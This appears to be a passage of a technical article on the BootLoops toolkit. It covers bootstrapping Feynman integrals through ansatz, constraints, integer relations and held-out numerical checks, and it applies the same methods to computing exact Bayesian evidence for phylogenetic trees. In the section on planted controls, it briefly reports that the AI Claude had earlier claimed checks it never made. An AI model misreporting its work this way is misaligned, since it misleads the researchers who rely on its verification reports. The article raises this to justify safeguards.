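$$\mathrm{Li}_2(z)=\int_0^z\frac{dt}{t}\int_0^t\frac{du}{1-u}=\sum_{n=1}^\infty\frac{z^n}{n^2}.$$

The number of integrals in the chain is the function's weight, so a logarithm has weight one and a dilogarithm weight two. For an elliptic curve, the functions integrated at each step can be modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions from number theory. Integrals involving K3 surfaces and Calabi–Yau threefolds require functions that mathematicians and string theorists developed to study mirror symmetry.

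Ansatzer then writes down every allowed function of the right weight and gives each an unknown coefficient. For the bubble, this produces

$$B(s)=\frac{c_1\ln(-s)+c_2\ln(4-s)+c_3\ln\frac{\beta+1}{\beta-1}}{\sqrt{s(s-4)}}.$$

The list of functions grows quickly in larger problems. Each function corresponds to a word, a sequence of letters whose length equals the weight. With seven letters there are $7^4=2{,}401$ words of weight four.

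### Removing the impossible candidates

In the third stage, exact constraints reduce the list. For the bubble, one is enough. The integral's value can't depend on the sign chosen for the square root. Changing that sign also changes the sign of the denominator above, so the numerator must change sign too. The third logarithm does, because replacing $\beta$ with $-\beta$ inverts the fraction, up to a sign. The other two logarithms stay the same, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ must be zero.

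Larger integrals need more constraints. Only certain letters can come first in a word, because a function calculated from a diagram can start out with singularities only at physically sensible energies. For instance, if only two of seven letters can come first, the number of words of weight four falls from 2,401 to 686. When the answer depends on several variables, the order of differentiation must not affect the result, and most words satisfy this only in particular combinations. The answer must also have the same symmetries as the diagram.

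Physicists are still finding new constraints. McLeod, Polackova and Walsh (2026) describe two classes, both based on discontinuities, the jumps in a function's value when one follows it around a singular point and back to the start. In the first, a particular discontinuity can't occur twice in succession. For example, going once around $z=0$ adds the constant $2\pi i$ to $\ln z$, and a constant has no further discontinuity. The jump in $(\ln z)^2$ still contains $\ln z$, so it has a further discontinuity. The squared logarithm therefore can't appear on its own in the answer if the rule applies at $z=0$. In the second class, a discontinuity gives the same result whichever others one takes first.

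According to Schwartz, between 100 and 1,000 unknown coefficients usually remain after this stage. For polylogarithms, often none remain because the constraints alone fix the answer. The textbook's objection still partly holds, since the list would not include the correct function if the alphabet were missing a letter, although the fit would then normally fail.

The fourth stage supplies those values. For polylogarithms, it uses auxiliary-mass flow. For the other geometries, programs calculate the maximal cut's integrals at one point, then use the differential equation to obtain their values at other points, with proven error bounds.

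The bubble has one unknown left, so one value is enough. At $s=-4/3$, direct integration gives 0.8239592. The remaining candidate, with a coefficient of 1, gives $\tfrac38\ln3=0.4119796$, exactly half as much to the digits shown. The coefficient is therefore 2, and the formula is

$$B(s)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{s(s-4)}}\,\ln\frac{\beta+1}{\beta-1}.$$

The formula and direct integration both give $\tfrac43\ln2=0.9241962$ at $s=-1/2$, a point not used in the fit. The acceptance test in BootLoops makes the same comparison, but to at least thirty digits.

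### Recognising exact numbers from their digits

In the fifth stage, programs replace the remaining decimal numbers with exact expressions. They look for an integer relation, a whole-number combination of given constants that equals zero. Take these three constants to thirty decimal places:

| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Li}_2(1/2)$ | 0.582240526465012505902656320160 |
| $\pi^2$ | 9.869604401089358618834490999876 |
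| $(\ln 2)^2$ | 0.480453013918201424667102526327 |

Nothing in the digits suggests that they are related. Given these values, a search program finds the coefficients 12, −1 and 6:

$$12\,\mathrm{Li}_2(1/2)-\pi^2+6(\ln2)^2=0.$$

Solving for the dilogarithm gives the centuries-old identity $\mathrm{Li}_2(1/2)=\pi^2/12-(\ln2)^2/2$. In a real calculation, the first constant would be the value of an unknown integral, and the relation would express it in terms of the other two.

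Trying every choice of coefficients would take too long in larger problems. The LLL algorithm, which dates from 1982, turns the search into a geometric problem. Each choice of coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ gives a vector whose four components are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $10^{30}$ times the value of the combination. The vector is short only if the coefficients are small and the combination is extremely close to zero. LLL finds short vectors efficiently. PSLQ, the other algorithm in the toolkit, finds the same relations by a different procedure.

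A relation is convincing only if its coefficients are small, because with large enough coefficients any three numbers satisfy a relation to high precision. Suppose each coefficient can be any whole number from 0 to $4\times10^{15}$. This gives about $6.4\times10^{46}$ combinations of the three constants above, with values between 0 and about $4.4\times10^{16}$. Dividing that range into intervals of width $10^{-30}$ gives about $4.4\times10^{46}$ intervals, fewer than the number of combinations, so two combinations must share an interval. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination that equals zero to within $10^{-30}$ and has coefficients of at most $4\times10^{15}$ in absolute value, but no mathematical meaning.

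Large coefficients also multiply the rounding errors in the last digits, so accidental relations that fit the known digits already exist with coefficients of roughly $10^{10}$. The coefficients 12, −1 and 6 are far smaller. There are only 15,625 ways to choose three whole numbers from −12 to 12, and the probability that any of these combinations would come this close to zero by accident is about one in $10^{27}$.

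The same argument explains why BootLoops needs such precise values when there are more constants. For $n$ constants known to $D$ digits, accidental relations appear when the coefficients reach about $10^{D/n}$. For 100 constants and 30 digits, this threshold is about 2, so almost any relation could be an accident. With 300 digits, it is about 1,000. Using values at several energies can reduce the number of digits needed at each, since the same coefficients must fit all of them.

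Schwartz accepts a relation only if its coefficients are far below the size at which chance relations occur, the same relation appears at two working precisions, and the program recovers a relation planted as a test.

The three-loop banana integral with equal masses is a successful example. Its solution is completely determined only with a boundary constant of about 8.414398, which equals $7\zeta(3)$, where $\zeta(3)$ is the sum $1+1/2^3+1/3^3+\cdots$.

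### Solving the differential equations instead

BootLoops has a second route to a closed form, which doesn't involve fitting a list of candidates. It reduces the diagram to its master integrals and solves their differential equations, starting from a value that is known exactly. For the bubble, multiplying the earlier equation by $\sqrt{4M-s}$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dM}\left(\sqrt{4M-s}\;B\right)=-\frac{2}{M\sqrt{4M-s}}.$$

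The quantity in brackets goes to zero as $M$ goes to infinity, which gives an exact starting value. Integrating from there down to $M=1$ produces the same logarithm as the bootstrap.

A diagram with many master integrals has a whole system of equations, which physicists try to rewrite in the form

$$\frac{d\mathbf I}{ds}=\varepsilon A(s)\,\mathbf I,$$

where $\mathbf I$ is the list of master integrals and $A(s)$ is a matrix. The advantage is in the single factor of $\varepsilon$. If $\mathbf I=\mathbf I_0+\varepsilon\mathbf I_1+\varepsilon^2\mathbf I_2+\cdots$, then $\mathbf I_0$ is constant, and the derivative of each later term is $A(s)$ times the term before it. One integration after another therefore gives the whole series, and this is also where the chains of integrals in the polylogarithms come from.

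Finding this form is difficult for more complicated geometries. Maggio and colleagues present a systematic way to construct it, and *On canonical differential equations for Calabi-Yau multi-scale Feynman integrals* (2025) does so for three- and four-loop banana integrals with two different masses. BootLoops has a routine that rewrites the equations in this form when it exists. The fractions in the equations can be enormous, so another routine calculates with remainders after division by prime numbers, which keeps the numbers small, and reconstructs the exact fractions at the end.

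This route is sometimes just easier, but some elliptic integrals require it. A torus has two independent closed paths, one around the ring and one through the hole, and integrating along each gives a different function of $s$. These two functions are the periods of the curve, and the maximal cut gives only the first. If the normalisation of a master integral mixes both, dividing by the first period leaves the ratio of the two, which changes with $s$. No combination with constant coefficients can then match the integral at every energy, even if it matches at one.

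Schwartz assigns each master integral to one of the two routes before calculating any sample values, based mainly on this test. Otherwise, a failed fit could mean that the alphabet lacked a letter, that the values had too few digits, or that no fit was possible at all.

### The thirty integrals

Schwartz and Claude solved thirty integrals with one to four loops, 24 of them using the constraints and integer relations and six using the differential equations. Fifteen of the thirty were already known. Schwartz writes that the published formulas for these were used only for the final comparison, and that all fifteen agree. He could find no earlier calculation of the other fifteen.

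| Geometry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 8 | One-loop pentagon, three-loop ladder |
| Elliptic curve | 17 | Sunrise, kite, Higgs production from two gluons |
| K3 surface | 2 | Three-loop bananas |
| Calabi–Yau threefold | 2 | Four-loop bananas |
| Sphere, with a K3 surface in a simpler sub-diagram | 1 | Three-loop scattering of light by light |

Some of the thirty integrals are versions of the same diagram. Five are versions of the sunrise, with different masses or a different power of $\varepsilon$, and three are versions of another two-loop diagram, the "ice-cream cone". Some of the formulas apply only to particular values, such as one for a sunrise with squared masses of 1, 2 and 3. The formula for a quark and an antiquark producing two W bosons covers only a single line through the possible energies and angles, but a collider prediction would usually need the integral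 away from that line as well. Even this restricted formula took a large calculation, because the diagram has 76 master integrals, 23 of them new.

The companion manuscript *Polylogarithmic, elliptic, and Calabi-Yau Feynman integrals from a hybrid bootstrap* gives a separate derivation for each diagram. One diagram is the sunrise with three equal masses, whose integral physicists already understood well, so it is mainly a test of the method. The integral's singular points include $s=9$, where the energy is just enough to create three particles of mass 1. The shape of the torus changes with $s$, but the whole family of shapes has a symmetry that mathematicians label $\Gamma_1(6)$. Because of this symmetry, the answer is a chain of integrals of modular forms, which the Eichler program can evaluate to any precision. The new formula agrees with comparison values to at least 140 digits.

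One of the new cases is the kite with unequal masses, a two-loop diagram made of two triangles with a common side. Shrinking some of its lines to points leaves a sunrise diagram, whose elliptic curve also appears in the kite. When the masses are unequal, the family of curves is no longer modular, so the formulas for the equal-mass sunrise cannot be used. Schwartz and Claude instead started at $s=0$ and carried the solution along its differential equation to other energies. The result agrees with held-out values to at least 125 digits.

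Curves of this kind also require a looser meaning of "closed form". Mathematicians don't expect the periods of a general elliptic curve to be combinations of familiar constants such as $\pi$ and $\zeta(3)$. When the search finds no relation below a stated size, Schwartz leaves the constant in the formula as a written-out integral. A user has to evaluate that integral only once, because its value is the same at every energy. But the formula is then less informative than one such as $7\zeta(3)$, and someone may later find a simpler expression for the constant.

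## Testing a closed form against independent numbers

A bootstrap calculation ends with a candidate formula that is partly derived and partly fitted to numbers. Schwartz accepts it only if it agrees with a separate numerical evaluation of the same integral. If $F(s)$ is the candidate and $V(s)$ the separate value, the condition at each held-out point $s_k$ is

$$|F(s_k)-V(s_k)|<10^{-30}\,|V(s_k)|.$$

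A held-out point is a choice of masses and energies that was not used to derive the formula. At every held-out point, and at two working precisions, the formula must match a separately computed value of the integral, which usually comes from auxiliary-mass flow. The test limits the difference relative to the size of the integral, so at least about the first thirty digits must agree, whether the integral is large or small. Many of the comparisons go to sixty or a hundred digits.

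### Why the test points must be new

The bubble integral from the previous section shows how little agreement at a fitted point proves. Its values at $s=0$, $-1/2$ and $-4/3$ are 1, 0.9241962 and 0.8239592. Someone who had never heard of logarithms could draw a parabola through all three:

$$p(s)=1+0.1633537\,s+0.0234923\,s^2.$$

The match is exact to the digits shown because three adjustable numbers can always be chosen to match three values. At the new point $s=-1$, the integral is 0.8608179 and the parabola gives 0.8601386. The difference is less than 0.1 percent, too small to see on most plots, but almost $10^{27}$ times the test's tolerance. Further away, at $s=3$, the parabola gives 1.70 and the integral is 2.42.

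A model can adjust a BootLoops formula less freely than a parabola, because the formula's coefficients are simple exact fractions. Two different fractions with denominators up to 100 differ by at least 1/10,000, so nobody can correct the twentieth digit by changing one coefficient slightly. A wrong formula with many terms may still fit by accident at one energy, but there is no reason to expect it to fit at another.

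A point used to choose between two candidate formulas no longer counts as held out. Trying several candidates at the same point does less harm than in machine learning, where repeated use of the same test data gradually makes the results unreliable. Even among a million unrelated wrong formulas, the chance that one would match thirty digits is about one in $10^{24}$.

Thirty matching digits don't always mean that two numbers are equal, however. A famous example is

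$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}=262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

The relative difference between this number and the nearest whole number is about $2.9\times10^{-30}$, so the pair would only just fail the test. Number theorists can explain the near miss, so it isn't pure chance. More digits make the difference obvious, whereas equal numbers keep agreeing. This is one reason to use a second working precision and to go beyond thirty digits. But a second precision doesn't expose every rounding problem. Muller's recurrence, for example, returns the wrong value, 100, with both sixteen and fifty digits.

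### The BootLoops standard

A formula can pass the numerical test and still be of little use. The bubble has the power series

$$B(s)=1+\frac{s}{6}+\frac{s^2}{30}+\frac{s^3}{140}+\cdots,$$

and at $s=-1/2$ the first 33 terms already agree with the integral to thirty digits. At $s=-20$, each term is almost five times as large as the one before, and the sum is worthless. The series also hides the fact that the answer is a logarithm.

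What Schwartz calls the BootLoops standard therefore has three requirements:

- An explicit symbolic form, with a stated alphabet. Every constant must be a classical one, such as $\pi$ or $\zeta(3)$, or have a definition as a written-out convergent integral.
- A standalone evaluator, meaning a program that calculates the formula for any masses and energies, to any precision, from arbitrary-precision arithmetic alone.
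- Agreement with the separate numerical values, as in the test above, at two working precisions.

Auxiliary-mass flow can't appear inside the formula. If it did, the test would compare the method with itself.

The evaluator matters because the same written formula can have different values, depending on how a computer handles square roots and logarithms. The bubble's formula from the previous section contains two square roots, one in front of the logarithm and one inside it. For negative $s$, a Python script gets the right answer. At $s=3$, both square roots are imaginary, and with Python's default choices the script returns −2.41840, while the integral is +2.41840. A test only at negative $s$ would miss this sign error, so the held-out points should include some in every region between the singular values.

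### How independent the two sides are

Schwartz puts the probability that two independently computed numbers agree to thirty digits by coincidence at about $10^{-30}$, and treats each acceptance as a hypothesis test at that level. This is not the probability that the formula is wrong, since a mistake shared by both calculations is much more likely than coincidence to make a wrong formula pass.

Auxiliary-mass flow can supply both the samples for the fit and the values for the comparison, so the same error can affect both. Suppose the program returned exactly twice the correct value of the bubble at every energy. The fit would then produce a coefficient of 4 instead of 2, and the formula would match the doubled values at every held-out point, to any number of digits. Irregular errors are less dangerous because they would spoil the fit. For example, no simple combination of functions would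 fit samples that were wrong from the twentieth digit on. The mistakes most likely to go undetected are regular ones, such as a missing factor, a wrong sign or a mass on the wrong line.

The comparison values come from a separate reduction, which protects against a fault in one set of reduced equations. But Schwartz cites the same program, Kira, for both reductions, so a bug in Kira could affect both.

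The problem of overlap is greatest for polylogarithmic integrals that still have coefficients to fit. When the constraints alone determine a polylogarithmic formula, auxiliary-mass flow is used only for the comparison. For elliptic curves and more complicated geometries, the samples normally come from the integrals of the maximal cut, although auxiliary-mass flow also helps with some of these calculations.

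Outside BootLoops, *Multiloop corrections for collider processes using auxiliary mass flow* (2021) applied the same method to two- and three-loop integrals for processes at hadron colliders and offered the results as benchmarks for later work. This is stronger evidence for the method than for the toolkit's implementation, because Claude rebuilt the part that solves the equations.

The most independent evaluators in BootLoops are pySecDec and FIESTA, which share no code with the rest of the toolkit. They usually give only a handful of digits, so they cannot replace the thirty-digit test. But even the first digit is enough to reveal a missing factor of 2, and a check against unrelated code can catch errors that a much more precise check against related code would miss.

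### Checking that it is the right integral

The formula and the comparison values can also agree because both were correctly computed from the same wrong integral. The sunrise diagram has two undetermined momenta, $k_1$ and $k_2$, and its three lines carry momenta $k_1$, $k_2$ and $p-k_1-k_2$, where $p$ is the incoming momentum. If someone types $p-k_1$ for the third line, the integral splits into two separate one-loop integrals. The programs will solve these without reporting an error, and the resulting formula may agree with the comparison values to hundreds of digits.

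The diagram itself exposes the mistake. Cutting any two of the sunrise's three lines leaves no loop, so the first of its two polynomials must be

$$x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3.$$

The mistyped integral gives only $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$. Seedling's preflight check tests for such mismatches before any reduction starts, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

The other integrity programs are Gatekeeper and Trust. Together with the preflight check, they record the source and precision of every reference value and confirm the output of the reduction engines with separate code. The source matters because a value used in a fit can't then be used to test it.

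A physicist still has to check whether the diagram is right for the physical process and whether the formula uses the same normalisation as the rest of the prediction, because these programs can't check either.

### What the digits in the results mean

Schwartz lists the number of matching digits for each of the thirty integrals. The counts range from 33 to more than 461, but they don't all measure the same thing.

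| Integral | Digits listed | What they measure | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-by-light box with crossed photon lines | 33–72 | Agreement with held-out values | The same comparison |
| Quark and antiquark to two W bosons | 37–57 | Agreement with held-out values | The same comparison |
| Unequal-mass sunrise, next order in $\varepsilon$ | 288–308 | Agreement with held-out values | The same comparison |
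| Three-loop ladder | at least 461 | Agreement with the published formula | 72 digits, auxiliary-mass flow |
| Massless double box | exact | Fractions in the published formula | At least 89 digits, auxiliary-mass flow |
| Three-loop banana, one mass of 3 and three of 1 | 195 | Precision of the constants in ball arithmetic | 47 digits, differential equation |
| Four-loop banana, one mass of 4 and four of 1 | 197 | Precision of the constants in ball arithmetic | 45 digits, differential equation |

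The results for the two banana integrals with one heavier particle are the easiest to misread. The figures of 195 and 197 measure how precisely the formula's constants match their exact expressions, and come from ball arithmetic, which calculates with proven error bounds. The independent check uses the differential equation that integration by parts gives for the integral, and reaches fewer than fifty digits. The formula still passes, but this is a different kind of result from the sunrise integral's 288.

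Most of the elliptic integrals reach a hundred digits or more. The lowest digit counts are mostly for light-by-light scattering and W-boson production, where the calculations are large. A result with 33 digits is about as safe as one with 300, because coincidence is already ruled out. More digits from the same method also don't add protection against a shared mistake.

Agreement with the fifteen previously published formulas, which Schwartz used only for the final comparison, is a stronger check. According to Sina, he and Claude reached these results by a new route, so a missing factor in the toolkit would probably have caused a disagreement. The fifteen cases include logarithmic, elliptic and Calabi–Yau integrals, so the comparison tests several parts of the toolkit.

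Fifteen correct results is still a small sample. If a hidden fault spoiled 18 percent of the formulas at random, fifteen in a row would still be correct about one time in twenty. At that rate, two or three of the fifteen new formulas would be wrong. The 18 percent figure is only a rough upper limit on the error rate, and it may not apply to the new integrals, which aren't a random sample of the same problems.

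Claude may also have learned some of the published formulas from its training data, so the fifteen cases are weak evidence of how well it finds unknown formulas. They are still a good test of the programs, because even a remembered formula has to match the numbers the programs calculate.

### Numerical evidence and proof

Schwartz says that agreement at a few points and to a limited number of digits is not a proof, even if the two sides share no mistakes. He places the method in a tradition of identifying exact formulas from very precise numbers, citing examples such as Stefano Laporta's calculation of the four-loop contribution to the electron's magnetism.

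One way to prove the formula is to show that it satisfies the same differential equation as the integral and has exactly the same starting values. The direct solution in the previous section does this for the bubble. For larger diagrams, the difficult part is often deriving the exact value of each constant that a program has recognised from its digits.

The missing proof hardly matters for a collider prediction, since no collider experiment measures anything to even fifteen digits. But a mathematician who wanted to use one of the formulas as a step in a theorem would need a proof of it.

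### Planted controls

A search program that finds nothing may have a bug or too few digits to work with. To rule this out, BootLoops users insert a planted control, an artificial case with a known answer, and check that the program finds that answer.

In a search for integer relations, for example, the model can calculate $5\pi^2-3(\ln 2)^2$, give the program only the decimal digits, and see whether it recovers 5 and −3. The planted relation should resemble the one the search is meant to find, with as many constants, coefficients of similar size and the same number of digits. Recovering two coefficients from 300 digits is no evidence that the program could recover 100 coefficients from 30 digits, because accidental relations with coefficients of about 2 would then hide a planted relation with coefficients up to 10.

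Schwartz recommends the same precaution for exhaustive searches. He points out that a planted control tests the program, not the argument behind it. If the argument leaves out a class of formulas, the conclusion may be wrong even if the program finds every planted case.

Claude had earlier reported checks it never made, which is a good reason to confirm that the comparison program can report a failure. The user can change the twentieth digit of one coefficient and run the comparison again. If the comparison still passes, the program isn't comparing what it should.

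### When a formula does not pass

If no candidate passes, Schwartz may still report a numerical value with a proven error bound, a closed form with some constants left as integrals, or a proof that no formula of the proposed kind exists.

A formula with constants left as integrals can also meet the BootLoops standard if the integrals converge and the formula passes the numerical test. Readers should therefore look for the comparison digits before deciding how far to trust such a formula.

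A failed fit sometimes helps identify the right functions. The light-by-light box with crossed photon lines can't be expressed using only the allowed polylogarithms, although its maximal cut suggests that it can. A simpler diagram inside the box involves a K3 surface, and solving the differential equation requires a function that no combination of those polylogarithms can equal. Adding digits or trying more coefficients would therefore not have produced a fit. The box is among the thirty solved integrals, and its solution uses functions from outside the original list.

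### Rechecking a published formula

A reader with some programming experience can check one of the formulas without repeating its derivation. The bubble is a good first exercise because any numerical integration routine should give 0.8608179 at $s=-1$.

1. Read the formula's definition in the companion manuscript. Note the diagram, the masses, the number of dimensions, the power of $\varepsilon$ and any factor in front of the integral.
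2. Choose several new points within the range where the formula applies. Include at least one from each region between singular values, and avoid points that the manuscript used for fitting.
3. Write down the integral from the diagram, without copying the project's input file, and evaluate it with pySecDec or FIESTA. Compare the first few digits with the output of the formula's evaluator. A wrong sign, factor or mass should show up here.
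4. Calculate the same points to at least forty digits with auxiliary-mass flow. The original AMFlow package is a better choice than the BootLoops version, and a reduction with Blade is more independent than another one with Kira. AMFlow itself requires Mathematica.
5. Calculate the relative difference at every point. Then raise the precision on both sides, for instance to eighty digits, and check that the agreement improves.
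6. Change one coefficient slightly and make sure that the comparison fails.

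## Computing Bayesian evidence as an exact number

In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a hypothesis, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, averaged over its unknown parameters. Statisticians use it to compare explanations, such as two possible family trees for the same species, but for most scientific models they can only estimate it. According to a 2015 tutorial from RevBayes, a program for inferring evolutionary trees, nobody knew how to compute it exactly for models of evolution. BootLoops can compute it as an exact fraction for some small trees, using programs that Schwartz and Claude wrote for Feynman integrals.

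### Evidence and the Bayes factor

If a hypothesis $M$ has parameters $\theta$, its evidence for the data $D$ is

$$Z_M=\int P(D\mid\theta,M)\,\pi(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta.$$

The first factor is the probability of the data for given parameter values. The second, the prior, describes how plausible those values were before the data were seen. The ratio of two models' evidences is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the odds between the models before seeing the data by this factor gives the odds afterwards.

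For the coin that lands heads eight times in ten, the fair-coin hypothesis has no parameters, so its evidence is $1/2^{10}=1/1024$. If the bias is unknown and every value is equally likely beforehand (a flat prior), the evidence is 1/495, as calculated earlier. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, about 2.1 in favor of the unknown bias. Someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely before the tosses should now put the probability of a biased coin at about two thirds.

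Averaging over the parameters penalises flexible hypotheses. A bias of exactly 80 percent fits these tosses best, and would give the observed sequence a probability of about 1/149. But the average also includes biases such as 10 percent, which make eight heads almost impossible. As RevBayes explains, every additional parameter adds another average of this kind, so a more complicated model has to fit much better to have higher evidence than a simpler one.

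### How the evidence resembles a Feynman integral

The coin's integrand, $x^8(1-x)^2$, has the same form as that of many Feynman integrals, as noted earlier. Any model of count data gives this pattern if its outcome probabilities are polynomials in the parameters. Up to a constant factor, the evidence is then

$$Z=\int_{[0,1]^r}P_1(x)^{u_1}\cdots P_m(x)^{u_m}\;x_1^{\alpha_1-1}\cdots x_r^{\alpha_r-1}\;dx_1\cdots dx_r.$$

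Here $P_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$, $u_k$ is the number of times it occurred, $m$ is the number of possible outcomes, and $r$ is the number of parameters. The numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_r$ describe the prior and all equal 1 if it is flat.

Physicists can write a Feynman integral in much the same way. In the Lee–Pomeransky representation, which combines a diagram's two polynomials into a single polynomial $G$, the integral is proportional to

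$$\int_0^\infty\!\cdots\!\int_0^\infty G(x)^{-d/2}\prod_j x_j^{a_j-1}\,dx,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the $a_j$ are the powers of the propagators. Schwartz matches the two kinds of integral as follows.

| Feynman integral | Evidence integral |
|---|---|
| Polynomials from the diagram | Probabilities of the outcomes |
| Powers of the propagators | Counts in the data |
| Integrals whose powers differ by whole numbers | Evidences for datasets whose counts differ by whole numbers |
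| Relations from integration by parts | Recurrences that add or remove an observation |
| Master integrals | A finite set of evidences that determines all the others |

Algebraic statisticians had already written models in this form and computed small cases exactly. Schwartz and Claude added the reduction, recurrence and modular-arithmetic programs from particle physics, which work unchanged on these integrals.

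In the coin's recurrence, given earlier, one more head after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses multiplies the evidence by $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This factor is also the probability that the next toss will be heads, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. After eight heads in ten tosses, it is 9/12, or 75 percent.

Evidence integrals are easier than Feynman integrals in one respect. The exponents in an evidence integral are counts, which are never negative, so a program can multiply out the polynomials and integrate the terms one by one. If the polynomials have rational coefficients and the prior is flat, each term integrates to a fraction, and the total is also a fraction. The bubble integral, by contrast, contains a polynomial raised to the power −1, which does not expand into a finite sum, and its value involves a logarithm.

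### From DNA to a polynomial

Phylogenetics is the study of how species descend from common ancestors. The data are usually DNA sequences, arranged in a table with one row per species and one column per position, or site. A hypothesis is a branching order for the evolutionary tree, called its topology, and the unknown parameters are the branch lengths.

The Jukes–Cantor model is the simplest description of how DNA changes along a branch. As *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) explains, it starts from a random sequence at the root and lets each site change independently. All changes from one of the four bases to another are equally likely. Let $t$ be the length of a branch, measured in expected substitutions per site, and let $x=e^{-4t/3}$. The probabilities at its far end are then

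$$P_{\text{same}}=\tfrac14+\tfrac34\,x,\qquad P_{\text{diff}}=\tfrac14-\tfrac14\,x.$$

$P_{\text{diff}}$ is the probability of one particular different base, and there are three such bases. On a branch of length zero, $x=1$ and nothing changes. On a very long branch, $x$ is close to 0 and every base has a probability of nearly 1/4, whatever base the ancestor had.

Using $x$ instead of $t$ turns the exponentials into polynomials and simplifies the prior. Schwartz gives each branch length an exponential prior with rate 4/3, which has density $\tfrac43e^{-4t/3}$. The derivative of $x=e^{-4t/3}$ is the same expression with a minus sign, so the two cancel in the change of variables, and the prior on $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

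Two species are enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose the first sequence has three sites, and the second matches it at two of them and differs at the third. Given the first sequence, the evidence that a single branch connects the two is

$$Z=\int_0^1\frac{(1+3x)^2(1-x)}{64}\,dx=\frac1{64}\int_0^1\left(1+5x+3x^2-9x^3\right)dx.$$

The four terms integrate to 1, 5/2, 1 and −9/4, which add up to 9/4. The evidence is therefore 9/256.

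If the sequences were unrelated, each base in the second would have a probability of 1/4, and the evidence would be 1/64. The Bayes factor in favour of a relationship is 9/4. Three sites are too few to show much, but the answer has no numerical error.

### Four species

A tree of four species, such as human, chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan, has three possible topologies if one ignores the position of the root. Each topology pairs the human with a different one of the other three species. Each tree has five branches: one for each species, with variables $x_1$ to $x_4$, and an internal branch between the two pairs, with variable $x_5$.

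To find the probability of a column, a program sums over all 16 combinations of bases at the two ancestral points. On larger trees, programs avoid listing every combination by using Felsenstein's pruning algorithm, which works inwards from the living species. *Deep Generative Models* describes this algorithm as the backbone of likelihood calculations.

Suppose the human and the chimpanzee have A at a site, while the gorilla and the orangutan have C. Under the tree that pairs the human with the chimpanzee, the probability of this column is

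$$f=\frac{(1+3x_1x_2)(1+3x_3x_4)-x_5\,(x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2)(x_3+x_4+2x_3x_4)}{256}.$$

Integrating each variable from 0 to 1 gives 31/4096. The same calculation for either of the other trees gives 11/4096, so the Bayes factor from this column alone is about 2.8 in favour of pairing the human with the chimpanzee. If the three trees were equally likely beforehand, the human–chimpanzee tree now has a probability of 31/53, or about 58 percent.

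Four species can show 256 different columns, but many have the same probability. *On unirational varieties with poset parameterizations* (2026) reduces their probabilities to 15 distinct polynomials. Some of these polynomials also have the same average over the branch lengths. The table gives the evidence of every possible single column for the tree that pairs the human with the chimpanzee.

| Bases in the column | Number of columns | Evidence of each |
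|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 4 | 103/4096 |
| Three the same, one different | 48 | 27/4096 |
| One base for human and chimpanzee, another for gorilla and orangutan | 12 | 31/4096 |
| Two matching pairs that cut across the tree's pairs | 24 | 11/4096 |
| One match, within a pair of the tree | 48 | 15/4096 |
| One match, between the pairs of the tree | 96 | 9/4096 |
| All four different | 24 | 7/4096 |

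For a longer alignment, the evidence depends only on how many columns fall into each class. All the columns share the same unknown branch lengths, so a program has to multiply the polynomials first and then integrate, instead of multiplying the single-column values.

This quickly becomes laborious. With 100 sites, each of the five variables can be raised to any power from 0 to 100, so the expanded product can have about ten billion terms. Their common denominator has about 456 digits.

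BootLoops therefore works with remainders after division by prime numbers, as it does for Feynman integrals. Each prime is small enough for the processor to handle in one step. The two-species example shows the idea. Its polynomial has the denominator 64, and integrating powers of $x$ up to the third adds denominators of at most 4. The evidence must therefore be $N/768$ for some whole number $N$ between 0 and 768. Multiplying each term by 768 gives

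$$N=12+30+12-27.$$

A program that keeps only remainders after division by 5, 7 and 23 gets 2, 6 and 4. Because $5\times7\times23=805$ is larger than 768, the only possible $N$ with these remainders is 27. The evidence is therefore $27/768=9/256$. Mathematicians call this step Chinese remaindering. With more and larger primes, it recovers fractions with much larger numerators and denominators.

### Checking the fraction

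Schwartz requires that two reconstructions from separate sets of primes give the same fraction. If the program had used too few primes, or a calculation with one of them had gone wrong, the two fractions would almost certainly differ. In the small example, dividing by the primes 11, 13 and 17 leaves remainders of 5, 1 and 10, and again only 27 fits.

This check would not catch a mistake in how the program expands the polynomials, since both reconstructions use the same method. The second check therefore integrates the original product directly, numerically and to high precision, without expanding it or using primes.

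Both checks still start from the same polynomials and column counts, so a wrong coefficient or a misread alignment could affect them equally. One way to test the polynomials is to add up the evidence of every possible column and confirm that the total is 1. In the table above, the numerators add up to 4,096 once each is multiplied by its number of columns.

Exact fractions also show when two trees are tied. In the example, swapping the gorilla and the orangutan leaves the column unchanged but exchanges the two less likely trees, so their evidences must be equal. The exact calculation returns 11/4096 for both. A floating-point program may return two slightly different numbers. A Monte Carlo program almost certainly will, and no amount of sampling can show that the true difference is zero. Long alignments rarely have such symmetric column counts, so ties matter mostly for short sequences and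 for testing software.

### What limits the method

The exact calculation works for four or five species under simple substitution models with exponential priors on the branch lengths. JaCK & Jill, the program that carries it out, handles four species. It gives the evidence as an exact fraction for the Jukes–Cantor model and the Kimura model, which allows some kinds of substitution to be more frequent than others. For more complex models, it gives a range that provably contains the evidence.

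Adding species increases both the number of topologies and the number of terms for each one. Five species have 15 topologies and seven branches, so 100 sites can produce about $10^{14}$ terms for each topology, compared with $10^{10}$ for four species. Ten species have more than two million topologies and 17 branches. Biologists often study dozens or hundreds of species, far more than this method can handle.

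The choice of prior can matter more than any numerical error. An exponential prior with rate 4/3 has a mean branch length of 0.75 substitutions per site, which is very long for closely related animals. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at little more than one site in a hundred. Other exponential priors also give exact fractions. With rate $\lambda$, a factor $x^m$ integrates to $\alpha/(m+\alpha)$, where $\alpha=3\lambda/4$, instead of $1/(m+1)$.

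Lowering the average branch length from 0.75 to 0.1 raises the Bayes factor for the single column above from 2.8 to about 16. The column needs only one substitution on the favoured tree but two on the others, and two are much less likely when branches are short. Both values are exact, but the first counts as barely worth mentioning and the second as fairly strong evidence. A user should therefore repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors before relying on the result.

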